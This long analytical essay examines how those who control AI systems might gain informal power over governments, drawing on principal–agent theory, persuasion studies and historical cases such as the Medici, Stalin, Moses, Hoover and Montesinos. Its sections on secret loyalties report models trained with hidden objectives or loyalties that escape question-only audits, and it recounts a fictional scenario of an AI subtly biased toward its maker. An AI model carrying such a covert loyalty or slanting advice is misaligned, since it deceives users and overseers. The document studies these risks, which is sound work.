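Many people who use AI still want governments to restrain the companies that make it, which seems to count against the idea that users will protect controllers. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

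People who don't use AI can't account for all of this support. Another Pew survey in early 2025 found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Even if everyone else in Gallup's poll favoured rules, about four in ten ChatGPT users must also have favoured them for the total to reach 80%. The real share among users was probably much higher.

However, these polls asked about rules in general, and respondents didn't have to give up a chatbot to support them. Culpepper and Thelen cite research showing that people who say they value privacy will trade it for slightly lower prices or a little more convenience. Americans also don't always prefer the government to technology companies. In a Pew survey from early 2018, 56% wanted those companies to restrict false information online even if it limited freedom of information, but only 39% wanted the government to do so.

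A legislator also has to consider how many people would change their vote over the issue. Suppose her district has 300,000 voters, of whom 240,000 favour a new rule on AI companies and 120,000 use a chatbot that the rule might disrupt. If 1% of the rule's supporters would switch to her because of it, she gains 2,400 votes. If 3% of the chatbot's users would switch away from her, she loses 3,600. Backing the rule would then lose her a net 1,200 votes even though 80% of voters favour it, and that could matter in a close race.

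The 3% is a guess, and emotional attachment alone probably would not produce it. If only 0.15% of the chatbot's users were attached enough to vote on the issue, she would lose 180 votes and still come out well ahead. A company would have to alarm ordinary users who find its product convenient to frighten her, as Uber did with its picture of a city without cars.

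## Control of advice: formal authority and real authority

A minister can do what the controller of an AI system wants without owing him a favour or fearing his users. When she lacks the time or knowledge to judge a proposal, she relies on the advice she gets, and some of that advice now comes from AI systems. Anyone who can influence what such a system recommends may be able to influence her decision, even if she has never heard of him.

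### When the adviser decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent studies the options and recommends one. Here the principal can be a minister and the agent her adviser. The minister finds out which option is best for her with probability E, and the adviser finds out which is best for him with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

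An informed minister picks her favourite option whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser is informed, the minister approves his proposal. If neither is informed, nothing happens. So if the minister is informed with probability E and the adviser with probability e, the adviser in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose a minister has a good team of analysts, so that E is 0.6, and an adviser with an e of 0.5. The adviser decides with probability (1 − E)e, which is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. The department then cuts the analysts and buys a strong AI adviser, so that E falls to 0.1 and e rises to 0.95. The probability that the adviser decides rises to 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, even though the law has not changed and the minister still signs every decision.

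| Outcome | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| The minister is informed and chooses | 60% | 10% |
| The adviser in effect chooses | 20% | 85.5% |
| Neither is informed and nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |

It is rational for a decision-maker to approve an adviser's proposals that she can't judge if two assumptions hold. The first is that some options would be disastrous, so she can't safely pick one at random. The second is that her interests partly agree with the adviser's, so his favourite option gives her, on average, a share α > 0 of what her own favourite would. His proposal is therefore worth more to her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can instead refuse to approve any until the adviser shows her that his is not one of them, but only if she can verify what he shows her.

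The cuts may even benefit her. If her favourite option is worth 100 to her, her expected benefit is 100E + 100α(1 − E)e. When α is 0.8, the cuts raise it from 76 to 78.4, before counting the salaries she saves. When α is 0.3, they lower it from 66 to about 36. Cutting the analysts is therefore sensible if the adviser's interests are close to hers, but it also removes the people most likely to notice if those interests are not close.

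A better adviser also gives her less reason to inform herself. In the example, where α is 0.8, each extra percentage point of E is worth 1 − αe to her, which is 0.6 with the old adviser and 0.24 with the AI system. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates have more real authority when their superiors are overloaded or pressed for time, as ministers often are.

The adviser may not want to help her check his work. In the model, he gains from her being better informed only if the share of his benefit that he keeps when she chooses exceeds e. If e is 0.95, their interests must be almost identical. A supplier whose interests differ from the department's would likewise have little reason to explain how its system reaches its recommendations, unless a contract or law required it.

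Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, who have their own interests and work harder when their superiors interfere less. An AI system can have real authority in their sense without giving its controller any. For example, a controller gains no influence when a model recommends a flood barrier for reasons he neither knows nor cares about. He gains influence only if something connects the advice to his interests, whether an open design choice, an unnoticed slant, or a secret loyalty.

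### Design choices and unnoticed slant

Governments make some of these design choices in public. Dunn (2026) notes in *The silent coup*, an investigation for the *New Statesman*, that Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Companies make such choices too. Dunn quotes an instruction to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, to avoid "woke" answers. People can at least argue about rules they can read, but other choices look too technical to argue about. Tumin and Edelmann (2025) point out in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* that AI systems help determine which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue. Whoever sets the ranking therefore influences the investigation before the investigator reads a file.

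AI advice can also be slanted without anyone intending it. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI advisers might favour the companies that built them because nobody thought about how their training could skew them. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch gave language models the sort of prompts that officials might write. In one test, a model drafted replies to the offices of two German politicians, both of which had asked what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The draft for Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, said the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the draft for Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, said it favoured caution. Both drafts expressed medium confidence.

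The two emails also expressed different worries, so the test can't show whether the model responded to the names or the worries. In other cases, similar changes made no difference. A separate test varied only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a research institute at ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when the prompt named a foundation that usually opposes nuclear power. Many people would rate the argument higher coming from the foundation, since an argument that persuades an opponent may be unusually good.

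AlgorithmWatch tested models, not people, and calls the tests small-scale. The tests show that a model's advice can change for poor reasons, but they don't show that the advice favours the model's maker. A minister is badly advised if a model repeats her own opinion back to her, but whoever controls the model benefits only if that opinion already suits them.

If an AI system slanted its advice in its maker's favour, this would matter most on questions in which AI companies have a stake, and ministers do ask such questions. A freedom of information request by *New Scientist* revealed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells AI to businesses. Nothing suggests that OpenAI slanted the answer, but Kyle would have had trouble telling if it had.

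Outsiders can also slant a model's advice. Dunn reports that in October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked four popular chatbots hundreds of questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources attributed to Russian intelligence, though citing a source is not the same as endorsing it.

### Secret loyalties

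A *secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a person or group other than its declared users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the term only when somebody deliberately caused the system to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. That actor might be a foreign state or a company executive. It could also be a head of government, for example if a state system quietly favoured him when it advised legislators.

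In July 2025, people found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it arose from what the model knew about its own origins. If so, the slant went unnoticed only for a time. The case still shows that a widely used model can give its owner's opinions special weight without any announcement.

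Auditors have had mixed results in finding hidden dispositions. In a 2026 study described in the research agenda, Lamerton and Roger built test models with narrow secret loyalties that affected their behaviour only under particular conditions. Auditors with a realistic amount of access who could only question the models and read the answers failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

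Auditors who can look inside a model have done better. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reports that the three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. A ministry that rents a model over the internet has much the same access as that team. The hidden objective was not loyalty to a person, so the result is only a rough guide to whether auditors could detect such loyalty.

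A controller who wanted to influence policy advice would need a model with more than a narrow loyalty. The model would have to recognise by itself when a question about, say, electricity prices affected his interests, and then choose a subtle way to help him. According to the research agenda, it is an open question whether anyone can build such a model with current methods. Even the test model in Anthropic's exercise took a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project" to build, one of the researchers told VentureBeat (*Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*). No public evidence shows that a deployed model has a deliberate secret loyalty, but this is only mildly reassuring given the failed audits.

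### How far advice changes minds

Slanted advice gives a controller influence only if people act on it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were randomly assigned a persuader, and their results were compared with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

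The AI persuaders moved opinion further than every group of humans. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 percentage points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

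Speed matters because it lets an AI system make more claims. Without limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

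The participants were paid volunteers from an online survey panel, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. An official who asks for a neutral summary of pension policy is in a different situation and probably knows more about pensions. But knowledge gave the participants only modest protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

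When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring about an election next year, but less so about a minister who signs an order a few hours after reading a briefing, because she only has to stay persuaded until she signs.

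In two other experiments, a slanted model helped people with a task instead of arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans form opinions on political topics and divide a city budget as if they were the mayor. Those who consulted a model with a liberal or conservative slant tended to move towards that slant, even when it went against their own party.

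The budget task is closer to a minister's work than a debate is, but the subjects were again members of the public. They also had no analysts, no colleagues who could object and no voters to answer to.

### Whether officials trust automated advice too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2025 paper by Medaglia that describes two forms it can take when officials evaluate policy. They may accept a finding without enough scrutiny and ignore local expertise that contradicts it, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The description is plausible, but it doesn't show how often officials make these mistakes.

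*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people over-trust algorithms, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to detect benefit fraud. The study also predates the spread of chatbots, which can answer an objection at length and in fluent prose.

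Even officials who treat an algorithm just like a human expert will approve most of what it recommends if they can't judge the matter themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser gains real authority because the minister is poorly informed, so an algorithm can gain it even if she trusts it no more than a person.

AlgorithmWatch mentions a possible case of officials following the part of a chatbot's advice they liked and ignoring its caution. Observers noticed that the formula behind the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025 matched the answers several chatbots produced when asked how to fix trade deficits. Those answers also included warnings that the formula was simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot.

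### AI advice in Whitehall

Dunn's investigation describes how AI entered the British government. He interviewed dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, most of whom asked him not to name them. His best-sourced account is of a cabinet meeting in November 2024, at which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI company DeepMind, told ministers that AI could transform the state. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, told Dunn on the record that ministers, a few months into office, had discovered how hard the job was and saw in the presentations a "way out of this problem".

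Hassabis, a senior figure at a company that sells AI, helped convince cabinet ministers to adopt AI by talking to them, as businesspeople have long done. His influence did not depend on a language model giving slanted advice.

Dunn also reports that officials used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years. He gives no source for this and doesn't explain how much the analysis influenced decisions. Using AI to sort hundreds of pages of bids by topic would leave ministers' authority intact, but using it to rank the bids by value for money might in effect decide some of them. The review also set aside £2 billion for AI and required departments to cut administrative spending by at least 16% in real terms by 2029–30. That could lower E and raise e, though Dunn does not show that the cuts have fallen on analysts. One unnamed official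 told him that an act of parliament already contained text from a language model.

Records of how officials use AI are patchy. AlgorithmWatch notes that the British government built a chatbot for its staff, Redbox, using models from outside suppliers. In summer 2025, according to AlgorithmWatch, it had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The records released for Kyle contain only seven questions, and the government refused broader requests as "vexatious". In Germany, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often used Claude for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

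Dunn concludes that officials are quietly handing over control. His evidence shows that AI systems now help to prepare much of what ministers read, but it includes no decision that came out differently because a company or government had shaped a model's advice. An outsider would struggle to find such a decision, because they would need the prompts, the answers and some idea of what the minister would otherwise have done.

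### The Apex AI scenario

A fictional story from 80,000 Hours shows what such a decision might look like. A president's plan to block a merger fails after bleak economic forecasts. The merger would join Apex AI, the leading developer, with Paradox AI and give them 60% of the computing power behind American AI systems. The forecasts come from a secret council that oversees all American AI development. Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and supplies its AI models, which have a hidden bias towards Apex that is too subtle for weaker models to detect.

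The story begins with one company advising the whole council, which goes well beyond present practice. British departments have used products from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and the main American developers are still rivals. The models' hidden bias toward Apex would have to be broad, since it affects forecasts, risk assessments and recommendations over many years, but researchers have built only narrow secret loyalties. It is easier to believe that the bias goes undetected, at least if outside auditors can only question the models. Paradox might have the skill to find it, but it wants the merger too.

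Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a president has good reason to accept a forecast she can't check when she thinks the adviser's interests are close to hers. Here Apex obviously gains from its advice, and any competent aide would point that out. But Apex doesn't need to convince her fully. In the model, a minister who distrusts a proposal can choose not to act, and the adviser then gets nothing. A merger goes ahead if the government doesn't act, so Apex only has to make the president unsure. The same is true of any business activity that goes ahead unless a public body stops it.

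In the story, citizens also ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, and those advisers, mostly weaker Apex or Paradox models, argue persuasively for it. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this step for a short period, but they measured single conversations, so they don't show whether daily use would sustain the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies could gain leverage by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for, even if everyone has equal access. A company could do this through a published policy, without giving its models a secret loyalty.

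### Better advice, and more of it

Ministers have never had advice free of other people's interests. An unnamed former senior civil servant who joined in the 1990s told Dunn that ministers were then "prisoners of their officials", who had a "monopoly on advice". Every paper and phone call went through the civil service. In 2020 Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, set up a data science team in Downing Street, known as 10DS, partly to break this monopoly. The prime minister could use the team's analysis to test what the head of a department told him.

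In the model's terms, 10DS raised E. A minister can also raise E by using a language model to question her officials, perhaps by asking it what a 90-page submission leaves out. AI advice may also be more accurate than what she would otherwise hear. Some of the language models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made more accurate claims, on average, than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. Whether AI increases or reduces a minister's real authority therefore depends largely on whether she uses it to check her advisers or to replace them.

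Competing models offer further protection. Suppose each of three companies' models has a 10% chance of giving slanted advice on a question, and the chances are independent. If a minister consults all three, the chance that they all give her slanted advice is 0.1%, compared with 10% if she consults only one. When the models disagree, her analysts know which advice to check. She still needs the analysts because disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right.

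Different models' errors may not be independent. Models learn from much of the same public text, so one set of propaganda websites might skew several of them. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials who prompt chatbots in similar ways could mistake similar answers for a consensus. Rival developers may also all prefer light oversight, so comparing their models would be least useful for deciding how to regulate AI companies. An open-weight model that the government runs itself, or an academic with no stake in the industry, would be a better check on that question.

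Competition also helps only if the same person hears more than one adviser. If each department buys a different model, Whitehall as a whole uses several, but each minister still gets advice from only one.

Breaking the civil service's monopoly could also shift power towards the head of government. 10DS worked for Downing Street, so it helped the prime minister challenge departments more than it helped departments challenge him. An unnamed source told Dunn that the technology department kept its staff off new AI tools because senior officials feared Downing Street might see embarrassing questions put to the government's internal chatbot. A Cabinet Office source said the office could not see the department's data and would not have been interested anyway. Even if the fear was groundless, it kept the officials writing AI policy from using the tools.

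## Historical cases of informal power

Officials have not depended on AI systems long enough to show how decades of dependence would affect a court or legislature. Older cases show how people gained and lost power over institutions that kept most of their formal legal powers. The five cases here are the Medici family in Florence, Joseph Stalin as secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, Robert Moses in New York, J. Edgar Hoover at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Vladimiro Montesinos in Peru.

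### Four relations between informal and formal rules

*Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky, 2003) defines informal institutions as socially shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. A habit counts only if others punish those who break it. Taking off a coat in a warm restaurant is just a habit, but a man taking off his hat in church is following an informal institution, because people would disapprove if he kept it on. Weak formal rules don't count either, since a president may exceed his powers because nobody stops him, without any shared understanding that he may.

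Helmke and Levitsky classify informal institutions by whether the formal rules work in practice and whether the goals of people who follow the informal rule are compatible with what the formal rules would produce.

| | Formal rules work | Formal rules are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible goals | Complementary | Substitutive |
| Conflicting goals | Accommodating | Competing |

Complementary rules fill gaps in the law, like the courtesies that help the US Senate function. Accommodating rules follow the letter of the law but avoid its intended effect. After General Pinochet left power in Chile, for example, the governing parties thought the constitution gave the president too much power but could not change it, so they agreed informally to share that power.

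Some informal rules compete with official ones, so people have to break one to follow the other. Most civil servants in a study of Ghana believed they would lose standing in their communities if they put official rules before their duty to find jobs for relatives. Other informal rules do what weak official institutions have failed to do. When the Peruvian army abandoned highland villages during the Shining Path insurgency, peasants organised their own patrols.

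An Argentine example comes closest to the argument from dependence. The constitution guaranteed Supreme Court justices secure tenure, but everyone expected each new government to stack the court. Helmke found that the justices responded more regularly to this expectation than to the guarantee.

Goals are hard to observe, and the published version of the typology compares outcomes instead, according to GSDRC's *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*. Helmke and Levitsky also accept that one arrangement may belong to several types and that arrangements change over time. Both points matter for the five cases, most of which are hard to assign to a single type.

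### The Medici in Florence

Fifteenth-century Florence was a republic whose governing council, the Priorate, replaced its members every two months. Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, dominated the city from 1434 until his death in 1464. Yet he served only three two-month terms in its highest office and rarely gave a public speech. Foreign princes went to his house to settle international business, which dismayed the officials they bypassed.

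*Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) explains Cosimo de' Medici's power by the way his followers were connected. It examines marriages, business dealings, loans and friendships among 92 elite families. The Medici's supporters were about as rich as their opponents, the "oligarchs", with median family wealth of 20,874 florins against 21,053. But the supporters had few ties to each other, or to the rest of the elite, except through the Medici. A typical family that married into the Medici had marriage ties with only two other families, compared with 4.5 or 6.5 for families that married into either of two groups of leading oligarchs. Of the families whose main route to the rest of the elite ran through the Medici, 93% joined the Medici party.

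The Medici married patricians from other parts of the city and did business with newer families in their own quarter. The patricians despised the newer families and seldom met them, so the two groups were unlikely to form what Emerson called a coalition. The oligarchs, by contrast, had so many ties to one another that no family could clearly lead.

This difference decided the final confrontation, in September 1434. Rinaldo Albizzi, the oligarchs' nominal leader, told his supporters to assemble their troops and seize the government. Only some came, and many of those consulted each other and drifted away. The Medici's supporters mobilised at once, although Cosimo was in exile in Venice. The government then recalled him and exiled his enemies. Padgett and Ansell date the confrontation to 1433, but Ianziti (2008), in *Leonardo Bruni, the Medici, and the Florentine Histories*, dates Cosimo's return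 to 1434.

Florence chose the members of its governing council, the Priorate, by drawing names by lot from bags, which should have kept any family from controlling the council. This check failed after 1434, when officials friendly to the Medici decided whose names went into the bags. The draw still took place, and the council still governed in law.

The check on power in Florence may already have been weak. *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407* (2014) reports that most modern historians held that a narrow group of families had ruled behind republican forms since 1382, though Hans Baron's work has raised doubts about this view.

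Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo de' Medici did not plan his family's marriage network and noticed only late how useful it was. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the victorious oligarchs refused to marry into patrician families that had collaborated with the rebels, so the Medici and these other outcast families had little choice but to marry each other.

Reviews in History's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575* recounts that the Medici survived challenges in 1465–66 and 1478 and fell in 1494. Cosimo's great-grandson Piero gave up key fortresses to an invading French army, and the Florentines drove him out. Foreign troops later restored the family, whose members eventually ruled openly as dukes.

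### Stalin and the party Secretariat

Pravda's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922) was a brief notice about what looked like an administrative post. The former communist Boris Souvarine describes a party secretary's duties as carrying out the leadership's decisions, handling the mail, filing documents and sending out circulars. Stalin was hardly a public figure at the time. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* quotes Nikita Khrushchev, who told a party congress in 1956 that 99% of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924.

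The post of general secretary gave Stalin extensive control over party and government appointments, as EBSCO's *Joseph Stalin Becomes General Secretary of the Communist Party* notes. Provincial secretaries who owed him their jobs could influence who went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which could dismiss him. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power.

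The Central Committee had a clear opportunity to remove Stalin as general secretary. Lenin advised his colleagues to find a way to do so in notes he dictated in the winter of 1922–23. They considered the advice in May 1924, after Lenin's death, and kept Stalin. Dependence was one reason, but several of them also feared Leon Trotsky more. According to Archontology's *USSR*, the party never legally defined its leader's position, so the Central Committee had no written rule for judging when he had exceeded his authority.

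It is uncertain how much of Stalin's power came from his control of appointments. Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, calls the sources of his power "much described and little studied". A provincial secretary might have backed Stalin because he liked Stalin's policies or wanted help against local rivals, regardless of who had appointed him.

*Stalin as Prime Minister* (Getty, 2005) describes how Stalin concentrated decisions in his own hands in the 1930s while the Politburo, the party's supreme policy body, fell into disuse. The historian E. A. Rees mentions an account from the émigré writer Boris Nicolaevsky that a discontented group at the 1934 congress sounded out delegates about replacing Stalin as General Secretary. If so, the effort failed, and Stalin ruled until he died in 1953. By the late 1930s he was having opponents shot, so only the 1920s offer much evidence about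 dependence without terror. In the 1920s his power mostly accommodated the party's rules, because the party still held its votes, but later it openly competed with them.

### Robert Moses and the Triborough Authority

Robert Moses never won an election, but he directed the building of many of New York's bridges, parks and expressways from the 1930s to the 1960s. According to Robert Caro's biography, *The Power Broker* (1974), Moses held as many as twelve public posts at once. His strongest base of power was the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public corporation that charged tolls and sold bonds backed by them. The tolls gave him money that neither the city council nor the voters had to approve.

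Caro explains that Moses protected this income by drafting a law that let Triborough issue new bonds before it repaid the old ones, since a public authority normally closed once it had paid off its bonds. He also wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with the bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, so the legislature could not easily take those powers back.

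Banks, insurers, builders, unions and politicians all profited from the authority's business. Mayors depended on Moses because he could finish a project before the next election, which their own departments often couldn't. In January 1954 Mayor Robert Wagner swore him in to two city posts but not to a third, on the planning commission, where Moses would help judge his own projects. By Caro's account, Moses threatened to resign, filled in a blank appointment form and put it in front of Wagner, who signed it although he had the legal right to refuse.

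Moses did not always get his way. He wanted to build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, but in 1939 the War Department refused permission. President Roosevelt was an old enemy of his, and the federal government did not need Triborough's tolls.

Governor Nelson Rockefeller ended Moses's power in two stages. In 1962 Moses threatened to resign, as he often had before, and Rockefeller accepted his resignation from his state posts. In 1968 the state merged Triborough into a new transport authority. The bondholders could have fought the merger in court, but their representative, Chase Manhattan, was headed by the governor's brother David, and the bank settled. Rockefeller was also one of the richest men in the country and did not need the favours Moses could do for other politicians.

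The historian Kenneth Jackson thinks Caro exaggerated Moses's influence. Much of the money for expressways and slum clearance came from Washington, and other American cities built the same things without a comparable figure. The influence Moses did have fits two of Helmke and Levitsky's types. It was accommodating, because he used the letter of the law to escape control, and substitutive, because he built things that weak city departments had failed to build.

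### J. Edgar Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in May 1972, under eight presidents. He controlled information, including material about politicians' private lives that he kept in his own office. His formal superiors were the attorney general and the president, and Congress set his budget.

Presidents wanted Hoover's information about other people and had reason to fear what he knew about themselves. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975–76, found that administrations from Roosevelt's to Nixon's had accepted political intelligence from the FBI. It also established that in early 1962 Hoover learned of President Kennedy's contact with Judith Campbell, who was close to the Mafia boss Sam Giancana. Hoover told the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, and then had lunch with the president. There is no evidence that he asked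 for anything in return, and he had no need to, since both brothers now knew what he had on file.

In 1971 Richard Nixon considered dismissing Hoover but did not. On a White House recording that autumn, he worried that Hoover might bring others down with him. No other evidence comes much closer to showing that a president left a legal power unused because of Hoover's files.

Beverly Gage's biography, *G-Man* (2022), attributes much of Hoover's long tenure to his popularity with the public and support from both parties. Fear was probably not the main reason he lasted. Presidents who kept him on may have found him useful, or thought dismissing him would lose them votes. That makes his case partly one of platform power, as Culpepper and Thelen describe it.

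Hoover's power began as a complementary arrangement, in which a capable bureau gave presidents information that the law neither clearly entitled them to nor clearly forbade. It became a competing one as his agents broke into homes and tried to ruin lawful political groups. Congress investigated this properly only after he had died and his secretary had destroyed many of his personal files. In 1976, it limited future directors to a single ten-year term.

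### Vladimiro Montesinos and the price of a check

Montesinos ran Peru's secret police for President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed judges, politicians and the media. He demanded receipts and filmed many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) used these records to examine which check on the government cost the most to buy. The data cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term.

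| Recipients | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 | $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000–1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million |

The judges' total is a guess, because the records are incomplete and McMillan and Zoido had to assume what 26 other judges received. The politicians' total is more certain. It covers the opposition members Montesinos bribed to secure a majority in Congress, whose listed monthly payments add up to $242,000, excluding one-off payments, cars and favours. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million a month, about five times the rounded total for all these politicians. A working-paper version gives the ratio as four.

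The figures for television are less consistent. McMillan and Zoido write that Channel 5 received about as much as Channel 2, which got $500,000 a month. Adding Channel 4 brings the sum for the three channels to only $2.5 million a month. But they also list a $9 million contract for Channel 5. If it ran for six months, as the other two channels' contracts did, the three together received $3.5 million a month, which is closer to the total McMillan and Zoido give. Either way, Montesinos paid far more for television than for Congress or the courts.

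McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the strongest check, and one reason they give for its price is bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more votes. Montesinos bought twelve members who changed sides and five who stayed in their parties as informers, and he could ignore the other 52 members of the opposition. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges to win a case. No politician or judge could ask for much, because Montesinos could turn to someone else. But any one popular channel could expose him, so he had to buy all of them.

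The other reason is that judges and politicians are easier to corrupt when the public isn't watching. Viewers who see a crime on television also know that everyone else has seen it, so they can protest together more easily.

The inference is plausible, but a price reflects more than the strength of a check. A 1995 reform let the government appoint provisional judges it could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73% of the judiciary. The price of courts was low partly because the law had already weakened them. Fujimori had also temporarily closed Congress in 1992. Peru is therefore not a pure case of checks failing while the law stayed the same.

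Bribes also can't be used to measure checks on power that nobody managed to buy. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million. The government then took away his citizenship, and with it his right to own a channel, and a judge friendly to the government gave control of the channel to minority shareholders. Montesinos paid nothing to the newspaper *El Comercio*, whose owners may have valued their reputation too highly to take a bribe. He claimed not to care about the newspaper because it printed only 80,000 copies.

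Vladimiro Montesinos's methods of keeping people loyal resemble those described in the patronage literature. He paid most of them monthly, so they always had future payments to lose. He also helped them with lawsuits, debts and promotions, and often talked about friendship. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. His videos gave him proof of everyone's guilt, including enough evidence to bring down the president, who therefore could not dismiss him.

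The tapes also led to Montesinos's downfall. His bookkeeper took one that showed Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides, and two opposition congressmen made it public on 14 September 2000. Channel N, a small cable station owned by *El Comercio*, showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets. Then the channels Montesinos had bribed broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. He was already weak after slow economic growth and an election widely regarded as rigged. Exposure alone does not explain his fall, since Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, survived the release of damaging recordings in the same year.

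Montesinos's network is the clearest example of a competing institution among the five cases, because a congressman who kept his promise to take instructions from the secret police could not also do his duty under the constitution.

### The cases compared

| Case | Resource | Who depended on it | Check that failed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medici, 1434–94 | Links between families, credit | Outcast patricians, newer families | Selection of priors by lot | French invasion |
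| Stalin, 1922–53 | Appointments | Party officials | Central Committee | His death |
| Moses, 1934–68 | Tolls, contracts | Mayors, banks, builders, unions | City control of money and appointments | A governor who did not need him |
| Hoover, 1924–72 | Information | Presidents, members of Congress | Attorney general, president, Congress | His death |
| Montesinos, 1990–2000 | Secret money, recordings | Judges, politicians, channel owners, the president | Courts, Congress, television | A leaked tape and an unbought channel |

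None of the failed checks in the five cases recovered and removed the person by itself. When a living person lost power, someone outside his network, such as the French king, Rockefeller or the owners of Channel N, played a decisive part. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but Emerson's theory would predict this pattern, because outsiders had less to lose.

The endings also took a long time to come. Even Montesinos, who lasted the shortest, had about ten years.

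### What carries over to AI

An AI supplier's clients might be as isolated from each other as the Medici's were. Twenty agencies that buy from one company have 20 links to it and 190 possible links among themselves. If each negotiates alone and keeps its terms confidential, none can tell whether the others get better treatment. But agencies of the same government don't despise each other as Florentine patricians despised newer families, and a central purchasing office can see all their contracts. Small countries that deal separately with the same foreign company are more like the Medici's clients.

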